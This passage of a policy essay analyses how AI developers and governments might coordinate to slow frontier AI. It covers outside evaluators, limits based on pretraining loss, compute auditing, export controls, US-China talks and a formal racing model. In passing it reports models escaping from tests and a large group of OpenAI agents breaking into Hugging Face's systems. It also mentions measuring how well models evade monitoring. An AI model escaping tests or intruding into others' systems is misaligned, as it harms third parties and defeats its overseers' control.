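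Both companies have therefore acted alone, despite their doubts about unilateral restraint. They resemble Olson's largest member, which provides the first units of a good and stops well before the group has enough. Part of the benefit was also private, since a company whose models escape from tests, or whose model weights (the files containing a trained model) are easy to steal, has its own reasons to fix the problem before continuing.

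### Paying for common tests

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate, including confidence that the others will cooperate and having little to lose if they don't. A leader can help with both. Outside inspection gives each company better evidence about the others, and conditional promises reduce what the leader loses if the others don't cooperate.

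Inspection has the kind of start-up costs that Olson thought a large member might pay. Somebody has to decide what to measure, recruit evaluators, and find a way to let them see secret work. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees, whether or not other companies did so. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of embedded assessors. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI also had reason to reassure the public after a large group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The White House had also encouraged embedded evaluation across the industry.

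Even an evaluator with good access may not reach a clear answer. METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR used the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold.

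Developers also have to agree on what to limit. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

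The Montreal Protocol could limit kilograms of CFCs, which are the same whoever makes them. Pretraining loss is not comparable across companies, because each measures it on its own private code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic divides text into more fragments per word than OpenAI does. This lowers the loss per fragment, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit than they were. Developers could remove that difference by measuring loss per character on the same hidden text.

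Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) raises problems that a shared text would not fix. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

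Kaplan warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Auditors could instead check what companies do with their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company slows down by cutting the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses more to serve customers. Each company would log the hours its chips spend on every task. Dean and Larsen think that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried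 hard to hide work.

A leader could pay to develop these methods, and others could then use them at little extra cost. But the leader could not make them open their records. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, and 虎嗅网 reports that they still disagree about whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to others. As Gowa would have expected, even three companies with a common interest have to bargain over who controls the tests. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination among companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

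### Whether any company is in DuPont's position

DuPont needed a rule to create a market for CFC substitutes, because few customers would pay more for one while CFCs were on sale. Leading AI companies don't have quite the same need, because customers already buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's models even though no law bans models built with less care. A company could still profit from a rule that its rivals would find harder to meet.

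In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei shape the rules because Anthropic was then ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown on its terms could have protected its position. GovAI reports that AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks have already provided a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal law (summarised in Khan, 2026).

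Anthropic's proposals include some protection against this danger. *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers test their models, publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator. A rich company could bear these costs more easily, but Lawfare notes that Amodei wants to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. He also opposes shielding companies from liability just because they comply with safety rules, and wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. However, exempting small companies doesn't help a rival at the frontier, the kind of competitor a leader has most reason to fear.

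The form of a limit also affects who benefits from it. A fixed ceiling on capability disadvantages the leader most, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. If every developer must instead wait 14 days after training a new model, the leader stays ahead. Anthropic adopted a waiting period, while OpenAI, which was behind it, proposed a ceiling. Each idea suits the company that put it forward, but this does not make either a bad one. Kaplan's technical objections to a loss-based ceiling would be just as strong if OpenAI had made them.

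The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may be the closest parallel to a rule that creates a market. Testifying to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap in AI. The restrictions may well make the world safer, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic has given up some sales for the same cause by refusing to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership.

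### What the United States could make companies do

A government can bind all the developers in its territory at once, which no company can do. The United States demonstrated this power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the forced withdrawal and a limited release of an OpenAI model at the government's request as signs of a licensing system, although the president's order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

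Suppose three of the five developers in the earlier example are American. If the US government stopped all three, the chance of disaster would fall from 9.6% to 4.0%. None of them would lose customers to another American company by complying, so the government would have solved much of the problem that Anthropic describes in its policy. The government would also have more reason to act than any one company, because it answers for the safety of a whole population. But its ability to withdraw two models for 19 days doesn't show that it would be willing to hold back a whole industry for years.

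The United States has less power over AI development abroad. According to Anthropic, democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, largely because of American and allied companies. Yet the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. No government can recall a model once people have copied it. If Chinese developers continued, an American pause would mostly delay a given capability, much as American cuts in CFCs alone would have delayed ozone loss.

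Access to chips could give the United States leverage over China, as access to trade provided leverage under the Montreal Protocol. But the protocol's trade bans spared any country that complied with its controls. A restriction that stays in place whatever China does can slow Chinese developers, but it gives them no reason to be careful. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". This would preserve the American lead, but it would also prevent the United States from offering to relax those controls, which is one of the most valuable things it could offer.

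### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China took some small steps in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

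This is closer to the Vienna Convention of 1985 than to the Montreal Protocol. The convention contained no controls, but it gave governments a place to negotiate when the evidence changed. A channel for reporting incidents could be similarly useful and, by Keohane's argument, might help each side learn what the other is doing. So far, neither side has announced a limit that would restrain its own developers.

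Whether two governments could agree to hold back depends partly on how they see the danger. If each would most like to continue while the other stops, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is instead a "trust dilemma". If the race could end in war or in both sides losing control, each should prefer that both hold back. This is the assurance game described earlier, in which verification and a visible first move can help. The argument applies only if both governments believe in the danger. In the early 1980s, American officials who doubted the science saw little reason to restrict CFCs further.

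### Whether a larger lead makes restraint cheaper

A company or state that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the economics blog Noahpinion, makes this argument and favours extending the American lead over China to gain leverage in negotiations and time to manage risks. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead depends on the same idea.

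*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a formal model in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

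Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is Δ greater than that of the next team. The follower can overtake by choosing a level of safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can therefore avoid being overtaken only if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

This is the highest level of safety that the leader can afford:

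| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

A larger lead makes restraint easier, and so does less hostility, so the two have to be considered together. If the leader's advantage grew from 0.25 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the level of safety the leader could maintain would fall from 50% to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, but enmity might rise with the lead if rivals feared what the leader would do with its victory.

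Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. The second finding is a problem for proposals to publish measures of progress, because competitors can learn something about how close the race is from Pachocki's and Kaplan's loss curves. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and developers that want an enforceable limit need some of this information to check whether others comply.

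Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study the trade-off between safety and speed in races between states. States have more ways to respond to a rival's lead than companies do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI projects if it thinks the rival is about to become dominant. A lead large enough to make the leader feel safe might therefore provoke an attack.

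Even a peaceful victory could be dangerous, since a company or state without competitors may be impossible to control. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October Altman described to employees a future in which one company uses its lead to stop everyone else from developing advanced AI. According to 虎嗅网, Altman clearly opposed this and preferred an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The argument is a good one, though it suits the company in second place. Amodei has presented the state as both a protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny, as The Decoder notes, so giving a government the lead would not remove the problem.

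The case for a larger lead is strongest if the leader will use it to work on safety and outsiders can check this. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead applies only while its lead is significant, so less careful rivals could end the commitment by catching up. Similarly, if Chinese developers are six months behind and do not slow down, the United States can pause for at most six months without falling behind.
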